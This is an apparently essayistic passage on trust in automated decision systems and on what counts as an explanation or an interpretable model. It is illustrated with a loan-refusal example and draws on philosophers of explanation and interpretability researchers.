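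According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, especially whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other.

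A loan officer could learn about the model's performance from a comparison of its past forecasts with actual defaults, and about its purpose from a supplier's note that it is for personal loans and not for mortgages. The explanations the bank could offer the refused applicant, such as the attribution, mainly concern process.

An explanation of how a system works can still affect beliefs about how well it performs. A loan officer who sees that the model ignores rent can infer that it will do badly on applicants with high rents, even before any of them have defaulted. Such inferences matter most when a system has no track record yet. They are less reliable than a track record, since a process that sounds reasonable may work badly.

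Lee and See add that trust with several bases tends to be robust, while trust with a single basis can be fragile. Robust trust can keep an officer from abandoning a good model after one unlucky forecast, but if the model has deteriorated, the officer may keep trusting it because the explanations still sound sensible.

### Trust in a contract

To say that an officer trusts the model leaves open what they trust it to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, built the answer into the definition of trust. They use the word "contract" for any behaviour that someone trusts a system to maintain in a given context, such as 85 percent accuracy or equal error rates for men and women. Their main definitions are as follows:

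- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person trusts a model to a contract if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to its actions.
- The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

A person is vulnerable in this sense only if they see some result as both unwelcome and possible. A loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. A person who perceives no risk is not trusting the system, so many experiments do not measure trust, because their participants could easily do the task alone or lose nothing if the model is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined ERASER, a collection of language tasks for testing explanations, and found that only two or three of its seven datasets demanded enough effort and had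 high enough stakes for a study of trust.

Jacovi and colleagues adapt the idea of a contract from Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment. Hawley's commitments are made by someone who can be blamed for breaking them, whereas a model only has to be capable of the behaviour, and any obligation falls on its developer. This avoids the dispute over whether machines can make commitments. Jacovi and colleagues also restrict the word "trust" to users who attribute intent to the system, and use "reliance" for everyone else. This is less satisfactory, because two officers with the same expectations would differ in whether they trust the model just because one of them attributes intent to it. The other definitions do not depend on this restriction and work equally well for reliance.

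A person can trust a system to satisfy some contracts and distrust it on others. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and crash on long ones. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the term "trustworthiness profile" for all the contracts that a system has to satisfy.

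### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use an example to show that even trust in a model's correctness is more complicated than it looks. They imagine a model that answers yes or no and is right only as often as a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern. With invented numbers, the example works like this:

| Group | Cases | Model is right | User who always follows it is right | User who reverses its answers for group B is right |
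|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 900 |

The model is useful only to a user who knows the pattern. That user can follow the model's answers in group A and reverse them in group B, which corrects the 450 of 500 that are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the patterns distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones are available to the user, rather than trust in its general performance.

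The example also shows why calibration to the system as a whole is not enough. Someone who expects the model to be right half the time is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 40 percentage points for each group.

An explanation might reveal the pattern, but so would a list of past results for each group. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest that revealing such a pattern can make the model itself more trustworthy. This fits poorly with their definition, since the explanation has not changed what the model can do. The improvement is in the combination of the model, the explanation and a user who can apply it.

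Reversing the model's answers also makes the user vulnerable in a new way. Suppose the developer repairs the model so that it is right in 450 cases in group B as well. If nobody tells the user, they will keep reversing its answers, get only 50 cases right in group B, and fall from 900 correct decisions to 500. The user was counting on the model to be wrong nine times in ten in group B, and no developer would agree to a contract to maintain that error rate.

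### Calibrated by luck

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when the user understands how the model actually reasons and finds that this matches their prior beliefs about how it should reason. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple model is not enough for intrinsic trust, because someone who knows nothing about a medical task has no prior beliefs to compare even a small decision tree with. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results, its record in use or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. This is like trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy evaluation. For example, a test on last year's applicants is good evidence only if this year's applicants are similar.

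Intrinsic sources of trust correspond to what Lee and See call process, and extrinsic sources correspond to what they call performance. Their third category, purpose, has no counterpart in Jacovi and colleagues' account, which treats trust in the developer as trust between people.

Trust can match a system's capabilities without coming from either source. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user's trust would stay the same. It is therefore unwarranted. The example suggests a test with three steps:

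1. Measure how much the user trusts the model.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the user's trust again.

The amount of change indicates how far the trust is warranted. Suppose three loan officers use a model that is right in 80 percent of cases, and an experimenter then reduces this to 60 percent:

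| How the officer judges the model | Expected accuracy before | Expected accuracy after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a tally of its forecasts | 80% | 60% | Calibrated and warranted |
| Goes by the look of the screen | 80% | 80% | Calibrated by luck at first, and unwarranted |
| Keeps a tally but overlooks some defaults | 90% | 70% | Warranted but too high |

Calibration concerns the level of trust at one time, while warrant concerns what would happen to that trust if the system changed. Trust can have either property without the other, as the table shows, but researchers often treat "calibrated" and "warranted" as synonyms. Jacovi and colleagues say that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated, and Wischnewski and colleagues use the terms almost interchangeably. Mehrotra and colleagues separate them, noting that a shopper may trust a website appropriately just because it looks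 professional.

The test needs enough time between its second and third steps. The officer who keeps a tally cannot respond until borrowers miss payments, which may take months. If the experimenter measured trust again the same afternoon, all three officers' trust would appear unwarranted. A larger change in trust is not always better, since an officer who gives up on the model after a single default would show the largest change. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly caution that people with high "trust sensitivity", a measure of how much people's trust changes with a system's reliability, may overreact.

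The definition of warranted trust is also easier to satisfy than the polished-interface example suggests. It requires only that some change in the model's capability could in theory change the user's trust. If the model began approving every applicant, including bankrupt ones, even the officer who trusts it for its polished interface would notice and trust it less. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts this officer's trust as warranted, along with almost everyone else's, since few people would go on trusting a model through every possible failure. A useful version of the definition has to state which failures should change the user's trust. For example, a bank that loses money when accuracy falls below 75 percent could require that its officers' trust respond to any fall below that level.

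Whether trust is warranted can also depend on facts that the user cannot see. Under the definition, trust based on a system's reputation is warranted if the system's reliability affects that reputation. If customers complain when a model deteriorates and its reputation suffers, trust based on that reputation will fall because the model became less reliable. Wischnewski and colleagues list reputation, along with a human-like appearance, among the factors that produce unwarranted trust, because neither makes a system more reliable, but the definition concerns whether reliability affects trust. Even a polished interface would be a good guide if the company designed one only for models that had passed its tests, though a user cannot tell from the screen whether the company does this.

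### The probability that a contract holds

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turned the idea of a contract into a formula. For Shen a contract has three parts. D is the kind of data on which the model has to perform, T is a set of tasks that measure its behaviour, and S is a rule that returns 1 if the measurements are good enough and 0 if they are not. In slightly simplified notation, a model f has this trustworthiness score:

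P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

This score is the probability that the model fulfils the contract, given B, the available evidence about its behaviour. Shen describes it as a subjective likelihood, so people with different evidence can give the same model different scores.

Suppose a bank wants its model to forecast defaults among next year's applicants with at least 85 percent accuracy, and with error rates for men and women no more than 3 points apart. D is next year's applicants. T measures the accuracy and the difference in error rates, and S returns 1 only if both results are within the limits. The evidence might be that the model achieved 88 percent accuracy on last year's applicants, with error rates for men and women 2 points apart. If the bank expects next year's applicants to be similar, it might put the probability that both limits will hold at 0.9. This probability is the bank's confidence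 in that outcome, not the share of forecasts the model will get right.

Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. A certificate might pair a model's results on new data with the conclusion that it will do equally well on similar data. Explanations can supply certificates too. When researchers found that an image classifier identified chocolate sauce by the presence of spoons, they could conclude that it would probably go wrong on sauce without spoons. In this scheme, an explanation of how a model works matters to trust only through what it implies about the model's behaviour, and Shen argues that people can do without such explanations.

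A score is easier to arrive at when the contract's data are available. With many samples from D, the bank can measure the model's performance directly, which Shen calls estimation. Without them, it has to reason from other evidence, which Shen calls inference. Developers of some early medical models mistook inference for estimation when they tested the models on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another.

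The formula is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust should match trustworthiness. Shen treats models as deterministic, so if the data and the rule are fixed, the model either fulfils the contract or does not. A score of 0.9 cannot match either answer. It can only be calibrated like a weather forecaster's probabilities, so that about nine in ten of the systems someone scores at 0.9 should turn out to fulfil their contracts. A regulator that assesses hundreds of models could check its scores this way, but an applicant who deals with one bank cannot.

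Even an accurate score is not enough to decide whether to use a system. Shen recommends combining the scores for different contracts with the possible consequences of failure before deciding how much human involvement a decision needs.

### Contracts that are hard to state

Jacovi and colleagues insist that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit, and Shen's formula requires one. But some of the things people most want from automated decisions are difficult to specify in a contract. Shen acknowledges that adherence to moral principles can be hard to express in a form a computer could measure, but urges people to try. Shen also grants that seeing how a model works can help when nobody has specified a contract properly, because a person may conclude that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates.

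Shen still thinks that responsible developers define the contract first instead of working backwards to it from the model. This is good advice for developers, but it does not help people identify expectations they did not know they had. The SCHUFA customer who asked what their flat had to do with their finances probably had no contract about addresses in mind until they saw in the score table that addresses counted.

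Fairness is difficult even when people can write the contract down. Jacovi and colleagues note that fairness has several formal measures and that no model can satisfy them all. For example, demographic parity requires equal approval rates for different groups, while equalised error rates require each kind of mistake to be equally common in each group. Suppose 100 people under thirty and 100 people over thirty apply for loans, and 50 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 130 people. It makes no mistakes, so its error rates are equal, but its approval rates are 50 and 80 percent.

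To approve 65 people from each group, the bank would have to lend to 15 younger people who will default and refuse 15 of the 80 older people who would repay. Approval rates would then be equal, but all the wrongful refusals would fall on older applicants. With these numbers, the bank could satisfy both measures only by approving people who will repay and people who will default at the same rate, which would make the model useless.

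The definitions of trust still apply to each measure separately. An auditor can have calibrated and warranted trust that the model maintains equal error rates, and equally well-founded distrust that it maintains equal approval rates. But if the bank says only that its model is fair, a customer may reasonably expect the measure the bank did not choose. Contracts make such a disagreement easier to see, but they do not determine which kind of fairness a bank ought to promise. Some writers think contracts can also supply criteria for trustworthiness.

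### Decisions without a right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration is the wrong goal for many decisions. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, as the tool said, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Asking whether the hiker was right to trust the tool reveals little about whether the decision was good.

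Benk and Sokol distinguish between small worlds and large worlds. In a small world, the possible states and consequences are known, and the probabilities are known or discoverable. In a large world, people may not know what could happen, what their options are or even what they want. Calibration assumes a small world in three ways. First, there must be a correct answer to judge the system's output against. Second, that standard must stay the same, although an AI system's advice can change what people believe and want. Third, the options and goals must already be settled, leaving only the choice of whether to accept the recommendation. But a hiker in fog who is deciding whether to rely on a tool could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

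A defender of contracts could reply that the hiker trusted the tool to fulfil the wrong contract. The tool was trustworthy for the contract "identify the shorter path", but "identify the safer path" was never one of its contracts. This fairly describes what went wrong, but it is easier to say after the accident. At the fork, the hiker needed to realise that shelter mattered, and a calibrated estimate of the tool's accuracy about distances would not have helped with that.

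Another reply is that calibration needs a better formal basis. Benk and Sokol attribute this approach to Guo and colleagues, who in 2024 defined appropriate reliance using statistical decision theory. Researchers assign a value to each outcome, work out how well a perfectly rational user would do with the same information as real users, and compare the real users with that benchmark. For the model that is right half the time, a rational user who knew the pattern would get 900 cases right, 400 more than a user who had the same information but always followed the model. In 2025, Hullman and colleagues found that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often specify the decision problem too loosely for this comparison. They argued that studies without this framework should count as mainly descriptive, because they cannot support rigorous claims about what users ought to have done.

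Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only because someone has already settled the decision problem, and that insisting on it would exclude the most interesting decisions. They are right that the benchmark depends on goals it cannot supply. However, the decision theorists' demand for clarity is reasonable wherever researchers say that people trusted a system too much, because that claim requires a standard for how much trust would have been right. Benk and Sokol propose judging decisions by the process that led to them, but they admit a difficulty with this, which is that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however well the hiker had reasoned.

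They object only to researchers applying calibration beyond its scope, and a single loan application can raise questions both within that scope and beyond it. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, so it can check its default forecasts for the loans it grants, though it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. No later record will show whether a family with an irregular income would have been better off with a smaller loan, a later one or none. An officer who considers only how far to trust the score may never raise that question with the family.

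## What counts as an explanation and as an explainable algorithm

The bank in the loan example could give the refused applicant a feature attribution, a counterfactual or the model itself, and call any of them an explanation. But a statement can be true without explaining anything. A field guide describes a bird accurately without explaining how it came to look that way, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what separates explanation from description. Many of their examples came from physics, but most of these philosophers assumed that everyday explanations of why something happened have a similar structure, so their theories ought to apply to a refused loan.

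### Laws, statistics and mechanisms

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises must be true and include at least one law of nature that the argument requires, and its conclusion must describe the event being explained. On this view, understanding an event means seeing why one should have expected it. For example, an astronomer can explain where Mars is tonight by deducing its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the position and speed of Mars last month.

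The bank can easily meet most of these conditions. It refuses every application that scores below 0.50, and this one scored 0.41, so the bank refused it. If the premises also include the model's weights and the applicant's data, the score follows from them too. A bank's rule is not a law of nature, but the theory has the same problem in biology and economics, where few generalisations hold without exception.

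However, some deductions meet Hempel's conditions without explaining their conclusions. Anyone can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. They can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, someone who knows the model, the score and the applicant's other data can deduce that the debt ratio is 0.45, but the score does not explain the debts. Wesley Salmon added the case of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills are irrelevant. A bank could likewise say truthfully that it refuses everyone with this applicant's finances who applies on a Tuesday, even though the day makes no difference.

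Salmon's remedy was statistical relevance. A fact C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). An explanation then gives the overall probability of the outcome, divides the population into groups until no further fact would change the probability within any group, and identifies the group the case belongs to. Suppose the bank refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, including 280 of the 400 whose debt ratio is above 0.40. The refusal rate is 40 percent overall and 70 percent among applicants with high debt ratios, so the debt ratio is relevant. If the rate is also 70 percent among applicants with high debt ratios who apply on Tuesdays, the explanation leaves out the day.

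The division cannot stop there, because income still affects the rate among people with high debts. Since the model always gives the same score to the same data, the division ends only at groups that the bank always refuses or always approves. A full statistical explanation would therefore describe everyone the bank refuses, and could be as complicated as the model. The same figures can also fit different causes. If people who pay bills late are refused more often, their debts may cause both the late payments and the refusals, or late payments may add penalty charges to their debts, which then cause the refusals.

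Salmon later required an explanation to trace the physical processes that lead to an event, such as the paths of two billiard balls up to their collision. For the loan, this would mean following the applicant's data through every calculation to 0.41. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard ball carries a smudge of chalk along its path just as it carries momentum, and that Salmon's account gives no way to identify momentum as what matters. Tracing every molecule of an expanding gas would also leave out that countless other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, a log of every multiplication in a credit model does not show which numbers could have been different without changing the refusal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper *Against Interpretability* compares such a log to a person who, asked for the reason behind an answer, describes how their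 neurons are firing.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks, looking for working parts larger than single multiplications. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend this approach because explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as one whose explanations concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes, and could turn out to be false. A loan applicant might not understand an explanation that meets all four conditions.

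An article on The Conversation objects that counterfactual explanations reveal only correlations. In its example, a bank alters a customer's data, finds that a higher income would have changed the result, and tells her that her income was too low. But the bank has stronger evidence than a correlation between income and score, because it ran an experiment in which it changed only the income and the score changed. On interventionist theories, where one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, this shows that income is a cause of the score. The bank still does not know the steps in between, or whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay.

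Philip Kitcher took explanation to be unification, or deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. On this view, deducing an object's size from its shadow does not explain its size, because people already explain sizes by how things came into being and what has happened to them since, and a second pattern would add no new conclusions. SCHUFA's table of twelve criteria does well by this standard because one scheme yields every consumer's score. A bank that wrote a separate reason for each applicant would do badly, even if each reason sounded sensible. Eric Barnes objected that astronomers can use the same laws to deduce the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, although only the earlier positions seem to explain the later ones.

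Several of these theories set no limit on the length of an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are explainable. According to Prasetya's summary in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, the paper examines four accounts of explanation, including Hempel's and Salmon's, and concludes that complexity does not affect whether something counts as an explanation under any of them. For example, a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. The four accounts do not include unification, under which the number of patterns does matter. The argument gives good reason to think that an explanation exists for any decision a network makes, but not that anyone could use it.

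### Three questions in one

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that earlier philosophers were wrong to look for a relation between a theory and a fact. People usually leave two parts of a why-question unsaid. These are the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that did not happen, and the relevance relation, which is the kind of information that would count as an answer. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may be asking why this conductor is warped rather than the one beside it, or why it is warped now when it wasn't last week. They may want to know what bent it, or what its shape is for. The SCHUFA customer who asked about their flat received statistics, but the kind of answer they wanted was a justification.

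Van Fraassen told a story about a man who chose a tower's height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, to suggest that in some contexts a shadow does explain a height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also complained that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so that the positions of the planets could explain when someone died, given a suitable relation of "astral influence". Van Fraassen can answer that modern science rules out astral influence, but then science largely determines which statements count as explanations. The complaint matters in practice because a bank that could choose its own relevance relation could pass off almost any true remark as an explanation.

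Contrast classes are useful even to people who reject the rest of the theory. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications from the social sciences, reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber. They distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. "Why did the bank refuse me?" can be any of the three:

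| Contrast | Comparison case | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instead of approving me | The same application with a score of 0.50 | My debt ratio was 0.45, and 0.38 would have been enough |
| Instead of my neighbour | Same debt ratio and time at address, but income adds 0.07, so the score is 0.51 | My neighbour earns more |
| Instead of last year | My score was 0.40, and the threshold was 0.35 | The bank raised its threshold |

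The debt ratio cannot answer the question about the neighbour, because the neighbour has the same ratio. The applicant's score has gone up since last year, so the answer to the question about last year lies outside the facts about the applicant, and no feature attribution would reveal it. Both answers follow a rule stated by the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. The rule works best when the two histories are otherwise alike. If the neighbour also had smaller debts and had lived in the same house for thirty years, no single difference would stand out.

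Miller says that people answering why-questions are good at guessing the intended contrast from tone and context. A bank's standard letter addresses whichever contrast its author had in mind. Many philosophers think that every why-question has a contrast, even if it is unspoken. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, and hold that a plain question asked out of curiosity calls for an unbroken causal chain.

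The contrast can also concern how the bank built the system. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. The reason may lie in the training data, the learning process, the resulting model, the choice of which facts about Nora to measure, or the values of those facts. Kasirzadeh distinguishes six kinds of explanation on this basis and argues that most technical work neglects the ones about design. This is a fair criticism of the loan attribution, which assumes that income, debt and address are the right things to measure.

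Kasirzadeh also maintains that an explanation's quality depends on ethical and social values. On this view, if the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman, saying so is not a good explanation, even if it is true and she understands it. But Nora's lawyer may need exactly this explanation, and its failure to justify the decision is a fault in the decision rather than in the explanation.

### How people choose among causes

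Even with the contrast fixed, there may be several correct answers. With the neighbour's income and unchanged debts, the applicant would have scored 0.51, so "your income was too low" is as correct an explanation of the refusal as "your debts were too high". According to Miller's review, people choose among causes and rarely expect a complete list. One short story about a fatal car crash, used in psychology experiments, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people mention only one or two of them.

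Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a story in which a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of his family might. Participants who read that he had taken an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who read that he had left early tended to change the time. Those who answered from the point of view of the truck driver's family more often changed something the driver had done. In another experiment, a man arrived home too late to save his wife, partly because of traffic and partly because he had stopped at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, which was under his control. People also prefer recent causes to distant ones, and unusual conditions to normal ones. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the air,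 although both were necessary.

Applicants may accept different explanations even when the model's arithmetic is the same. One who took out a large loan last month would probably accept the debt ratio as the explanation. Another whose employer has just cut their hours might pick income instead, and one who knows about the new threshold might blame the bank.

Miller argues that explanations are social, since a good explainer considers what the listener already believes, and that people find causes more satisfying than statistical generalisations. Miller concludes that a diagram of a model's causal chain does not by itself count as an explanation for a lay user, and that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps non-experts.

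These findings describe which explanations people accept, but those are not always the explanations people should be given. A bank that always cited the most controllable cause would nearly always blame the borrower. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better for producing trust. Such trust would be unwarranted. The evidence also concerns everyday explanation, whereas an auditor looking for discrimination needs more than one or two selected causes.

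### Definitions of an interpretable model

An algorithm is explainable, in the broad sense, if someone can explain its outputs adequately, either from the model itself or with a post hoc method. Attempts to say more than this have mostly been about the word "interpretable", which Miller and others use to mean the same thing. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton found four ideas behind the word:

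- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a single solution.
- Post hoc interpretability: people can get useful information about the model's outputs afterwards, for instance from a written account or from similar past cases.

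A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Lipton argued that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are not always more interpretable than deep neural networks, contrary to a common claim. A linear model may need thousands of inputs, or heavily processed ones, to match a network that works on raw data. Its weights can also mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model accounts for age. Lipton noted that human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post hoc sense, and concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first choose a definition.

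Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Since this does not say which terms are understandable, they focused mostly on how to test for interpretability. Application-grounded evaluation uses real users on a real task. For example, a bank could measure whether loan officers catch more of the model's errors with an explanation than without one. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task and often lay participants, who might predict the model's output from an explanation or say what change in the input would alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a substitute measure, such as the number of inputs with nonzero weights.

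The substitute is easy to use, but its value depends on how strong the earlier evidence is that people understand models with few weights better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested collecting results for many methods on many real tasks to learn which tasks call for similar explanations. They expected the answer to depend on how much time users have, how much they know, and whether they want to understand one decision or the whole model.

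Later work has not settled on a definition, but it has made the user an explicit part of it. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), Zhou and Danks hold that interpretability is not an intrinsic property of a model, because engineers, users and the people affected by it have different goals. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea. They call a model interpretable to a user if and only if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating its inputs into those terms and letting the user draw the conclusion. For example, if the model refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45, a loan officer who is told that the applicant has "high debts" should also conclude "refuse".

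Checking this for every input is impossible for all but the smallest models. There are about 10^30 possible pictures of 100 black or white pixels. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a few concepts that carry all the relevant information, since ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 combinations. The definition is exact, but it can be read in two ways. If the officer's conclusion is a judgement about who will repay, a more accurate model is uninterpretable wherever it differs from the officer. If the conclusion is a prediction of what the model will do, the model would be perfectly interpretable to an officer who had memorised its answers without knowing any reason for them.

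Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offer a fuller theory. They show how to derive measures and model designs from a description of the user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they set three requirements. The model must use each concept as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" fails the third requirement even if every condition is clear. A different kind of user would need different requirements.

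Other recent work counts disclosure as part of interpretability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability mainly by a model's form, including whether people can analyse its computations. Its definition also covers whether outsiders can query the model, whether its owner has released the code, whether anyone has documented the training and whether others could retrain the model, because a full understanding depends on these too. These criteria are independent of how easy the computations are to analyse, so a short formula that a bank kept secret would do well on ease of analysis but badly on disclosure.

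### Four counterexamples

The simplest criterion is that a person can do the calculation. Suppose a lender compresses each applicant's bank statements into two numbers, F1 and F2, and computes the score as 0.3 × F1 − 0.2 × F2. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the score, so the formula is simulatable. But if nobody knows what F1 stands for, reproducing the score does not help an applicant understand it.

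One possible condition for an explainable algorithm is that every part of the model has a plain meaning. A decision tree can meet this condition by reaching its decision through a series of questions such as "Is the debt ratio above 0.40?" But a tree with 20 levels of questions can have 1,048,576 end points. An applicant can follow the path that led to their own refusal, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind or tell from reading it whether self-employed people do worse overall. For this reason, Lipton distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output.

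A small model with meaningful inputs meets both conditions, but its reader may still not understand it. Lipton cites a 2011 technical report in which FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. If such a model gives the debt ratio a weight of −4.2, an analyst can work out that each 0.10 increase in the ratio multiplies the odds of repayment by about 0.66, but most applicants would not know how to do this.

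The remaining approach is full disclosure. A bank could publish its source code and every weight, and anyone who also had the applicant's data could deduce the refusal, as Hempel required of an explanation. But a neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and what the model has learned about debt is spread across the weights. An auditor could still use the release to run tests, but the applicant would get accurate information that doesn't answer their question.

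Algorithmic transparency is even less relevant to the applicant's concern, because a proof that training has only one solution does not explain any particular refusal. Post hoc interpretability avoids all four counterexamples, since the explanation can be as short and plain as the reader needs, but the explanation may not be true of the model.

### Short accounts and complete ones

An explanation that a person can understand usually leaves out some factors, and those factors may have decided the case. Suppose a bank uses a larger model with 200 inputs to score a loan application. The score starts at 0.55, and the three most important inputs lower it by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The other 197 lower it by about 0.0005 each on average, or about 0.10 in total, so the final score is 0.41 and the bank refuses the loan. A letter that names the three main factors is short and accurate, but with those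 factors alone the score would be 0.51 and the bank would have approved the loan. A letter listing all 200 inputs would account for the refusal, but hardly anyone could take it in.

Short explanations can also affect how people treat exceptions. In an experiment that Miller describes, Williams and colleagues asked some participants to explain a set of categories while learning them. These participants became better than others at classifying typical cases and worse at unusual ones. A loan officer who has learned that the model "is mostly about debt" may likewise misjudge an applicant whose case depends on something other than debt.

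Better concepts can ease the conflict. Physicists explain what a gas does using pressure and temperature instead of the paths of its molecules, because these few quantities still capture what matters. If 150 of the small inputs all describe how an applicant spends money and together account for 0.09 of the reduction, the bank can report them as one factor. This works only if the group matches a concept the reader already has, so a line such as "other factors: −0.10" would complete the sum without explaining the reduction.

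Choosing between a short and a complete account of one model is different from choosing between an accurate model and an interpretable one. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models, and they built interpretable language models that match the performance of equivalent opaque ones. Many researchers believe instead that the trade-off is unavoidable because interpretable models can represent fewer patterns. The result weakens the case for choosing an opaque model for its accuracy, but some steps in an interpretable model can be hard to follow. A model that reasons from a few shared concepts still has to get those concepts from raw data, for example by deciding from a year of bank statements that an income is "irregular", and that step can be as complicated as before.

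### Who is asking, and for what purpose

Each counterexample meets its criterion and fails someone who has a particular use for the explanation. It need not fail everyone:

| Model | Applicant: why did you refuse me? | Analyst: what will it decide next? | Auditor: does it treat women and men alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula, meaningless inputs | No help | Easy to work out | Only by testing its decisions |
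| Tree with a million end points | One path of 20 questions | Easy for one case at a time | Only by testing its decisions |
| Logistic regression | Little help without an expert | Easy to work out | Partly from the weights |
| Code and weights of a neural network | No help | Only by running it | Only by testing its decisions |

Whether the tree is explainable depends on who needs the explanation and for what purpose. A standard that depends on the user can still be precise. Whether a door is wide enough depends on what has to go through it, but we can still measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in defence of Hempel's project, arguing that any theory can accept that different audiences want different things explained. People's interests would be a problem for a theory like Hempel's only if they still determined what counted as an explanation after someone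 had completely specified the question. In the loan example, once the comparison is with the neighbour, the difference in income is the right answer for the applicant, the bank and the auditor alike.

The definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* already has this form, since it uses "if and only if" and leaves a blank for the user. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that experts in each industry fill in such blanks with a set of constraints, all of which a model must meet to count as interpretable. A bank could fill in the blank by turning one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments into a test. A credit model would be explainable to trained analysts if and only if nine in ten of them, given the model and an hour, could correctly predict at least 45 of 50 decisions.

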